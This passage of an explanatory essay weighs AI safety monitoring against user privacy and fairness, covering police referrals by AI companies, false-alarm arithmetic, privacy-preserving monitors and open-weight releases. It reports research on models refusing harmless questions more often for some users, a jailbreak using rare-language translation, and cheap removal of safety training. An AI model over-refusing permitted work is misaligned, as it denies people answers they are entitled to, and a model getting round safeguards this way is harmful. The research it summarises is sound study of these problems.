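A false alarm can therefore extend storage from a month to two years. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the safety systems flag it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

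Such controls protect users from curious employees, but not from governments with a legal right to the data. OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025. Of these, 75 sought content, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of them. In the first half of 2026 the total rose to 794, including 146 for content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Some requests seek the identity of the user behind a known conversation. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes one from American investigators working on a child abuse case. That is a good reason to want the data, but a government could use the same power against a dissident if the company has kept the conversations.

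### When companies tell the police

Companies also report users on their own initiative. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then read them in context. It notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

OpenAI used to report far fewer people. In June 2025 its systems flagged an 18-year-old in British Columbia who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to *The chatbot killer* in the Financial Express. The company's leaders banned the account but decided the case did not meet their threshold for a report. In February 2026 a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, and the police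 identified the same user as the suspect.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, summarising *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says OpenAI had been referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer many more, but its lawyers argued for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress police can cause by arriving unannounced at a young person's home. OpenAI has since said it would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it appeared today.

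OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is an annual rate of over 800, more than 25 times the earlier rate. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it hasn't published how many led to charges or how many concerned people who posed no danger. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to including those figures.

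A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He had also repeatedly called and texted her and sent her photographs of guns, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The police could therefore check the threat against his behaviour outside the chat.

A case in Brazil is harder to judge. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) describes a farmer whose messages suggested a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities, and officers arrested him the day before they believed he would act. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him because the police had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. The court ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the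 boy. The arrest may have saved the child's life or jailed a disturbed man who would never have acted. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Anthropic reports users too. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that a reviewer judged one of the woman's entries a credible threat and told the police. She faces up to 15 years in prison, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The Florida statute covers only threats made where another person may view them. A court may have to decide whether a chat with Claude qualifies because Anthropic's staff can open it.

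None of these cases involved a catastrophe in the sense that catastrophic-risk researchers use. But a company looking for someone building a biological weapon would probably follow the same steps, and it would be looking for something even rarer.

### How rare dangers produce false alarms

Rarity makes accurate monitoring very difficult. Suppose that 100 of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous is

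$$\frac{95}{95 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading about 100,000 innocent people's conversations. They also make mistakes. If they refer 90% of the true alarms and just 1% of the false ones to the police, the police receive about 86 correct reports and 1,000 mistaken ones.

The mistakes may not fall evenly. Suppose that speakers of one dialect write a tenth of the conversations and that the filter wrongly flags 0.2% of theirs, compared with 0.1% of everyone else's. Their share of the false alarms is

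$$\frac{10 \text{ million} \times 0.2\%}{10 \text{ million} \times 0.2\% + 90 \text{ million} \times 0.1\%} = \frac{20{,}000}{110{,}000} \approx 18\%.$$

A filter that was equally accurate for every dialect would remove this unfairness but leave most of the false alarms. A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more real cases. With any filter, people still have to decide how many innocent users' conversations strangers should read to catch one more dangerous user.

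### Monitoring without reading everything

Some systems try to detect misuse while showing staff less of what users write. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024), looks for patterns across many conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and uses a model to describe each remaining group. Another model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

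Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that single conversations did not reveal. It found and removed a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Clio also exposed false alarms from Anthropic's filters, which had flagged job seekers for putting personal details in their own résumés and players of *Dungeons & Dragons* for discussing combat.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also limits what it can find. If only one person asks about making a virus more infectious, Clio discards that conversation because there is no group of similar users to hide it in. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer misuse but expose more people. Anthropic also had to trace an anonymous pattern back to particular users to remove the spam accounts. And Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions, with no mathematical guarantee. Differential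 privacy would provide one by making any one person's data almost irrelevant to the result, but it would not solve the problem, because a report to the police has to depend on one person's data.

OpenAI has designed a different system, Private Safety Processing, for business customers. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI заборонить зловживати розмовами з ChatGT*, only the customer holds the encryption keys. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across requests and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of violation, but OpenAI's staff can't read the text even after a violation is flagged. Customers can check their own logs and share extracts if they want to appeal.

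This could protect a hospital's records while still catching an AI agent that keeps working after an order to stop. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, who is unlikely to investigate honestly. An innocent customer may also have to reveal private text to prove that an alarm was false. Both designs ease the conflict for studying trends and blocking automated abuse. But before a company reports a user to the police, a person needs to read what that user wrote, because a signal alone is a poor reason to send officers to someone's home.

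### Safeguards that treat users unequally

Some real filters have unequal error rates like those in the dialect example. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The labels in the training data were part of the cause. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its likely dialect.

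Better data can correct some errors of this kind. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) examines a toxicity filter that had learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse because they often appeared in insults. Adding harmless sentences containing those words to the training data reduced the bias without making the filter less accurate overall.

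Language models can also refuse some users more often than others. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users before asking it for forbidden information. It refused more often when the user was young, female or Asian American, and even the American football team the user supported affected how often it refused. The model also tended to refuse to argue for political positions the user would probably dislike.

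*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested Claude 3 Opus on ordinary questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a biography of the user. The model refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6% without a biography. It declined to answer some questions about nuclear power and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

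The questions were harmless, so these extra refusals prevented no attack. Someone who wanted to build a weapon could leave out the biography. Correcting this kind of inequality does not reduce safety, and developers could test for it by changing only the user's description, as researchers do with names on résumés. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have different rates or biases.

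Making safeguards work equally well in every language can even reduce both harms. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Speakers of those languages had weaker protection from harmful answers, and anyone with a translation program could exploit the weakness.

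The two aims conflict when information about the user bears on the risk. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons from anyone OpenAI's software judges to be under 18. An adult whom the software misjudges can get the fuller answers by confirming their age through an outside company, but they lose some privacy because of how they write or behave. The software could also make this mistake more often for some groups than for others. OpenAI's new limits on details of past mass attacks avoid the problem because they apply to everyone, but they also restrict historians.

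A developer could reserve detailed answers about dangerous viruses for verified biologists. That would keep the information from most attackers without stopping vaccine research. But it would favour people at well-known institutions over independent researchers and those in countries where the developer can't easily check credentials. A fairer verification process would help, but some people with legitimate questions would still go without answers.

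### Whether to publish a model's weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids both the monitoring and the risk of being reported by mistake. This privacy protects someone who keeps a diary with the model, but also someone who uses it to plan an attack. The developer can't ban the user, and it can't recall the copies if it later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.

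Fairness researchers have good reasons to want open weights. Karvonen and Marks, for example, could test their edit for race and gender only on open models. Catastrophic-risk researchers benefit too. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, built their 56 models with hidden behaviours from an open one. Open weights also widen access. OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that it released open-weight models to "democratize access to powerful AI". A hospital or a small country can adapt such a model without sending its data abroad or needing an American company's permission.

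The main argument against publishing model weights is that safeguards are easy to remove. Gade and colleagues (*BadLlama*, 2023) undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 13B for less than $200, with little loss of general ability. Filtering the training data gives more lasting protection, but O'Brien and colleagues found ways around that too.

People have already used open models to do serious, though not catastrophic, harm. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month and judged almost 3,000 of them to be criminal images of child sexual abuse. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them. People also use open image generators to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent. Publishing model weights can therefore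 increase privacy harms and harms to women, so fairness and privacy concerns do not all favor openness.

There is less evidence that open weights have made catastrophe more likely. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. It found that most misuse studies had not measured this. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

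OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The result still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and was at most slightly more capable at biology than other open models. This is the right kind of test, but the company ran it on its own product. Comparing each model with earlier open models could also miss a large total risk that builds up through small increases over many releases.

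Developers can reduce the conflict by letting outside researchers inspect a model's activations on the developer's servers, where the developer can withdraw access. They can also filter dangerous subjects out of the training data of models they plan to publish, or publish a model only after a closed version has been in use for some time. These measures give researchers much of what they need for audits, but do less for people who want a model that no company can monitor, change or switch off.

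That leaves two dangers, both of which concern catastrophic-risk researchers. Publishing a very capable model could give a small group the means to kill many people. Withholding every such model would leave a few companies and governments in sole control of the technology, one of the conditions that could allow a lasting dictatorship. Because a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back, waiting is favoured when tests can't rule out serious help with weapons, provided that outsiders can examine the model in the meantime. For models well below that level, the known benefits of publishing for research and privacy outweigh an unmeasured risk of catastrophe, though image generators need separate limits because of the abuse they already make possible.
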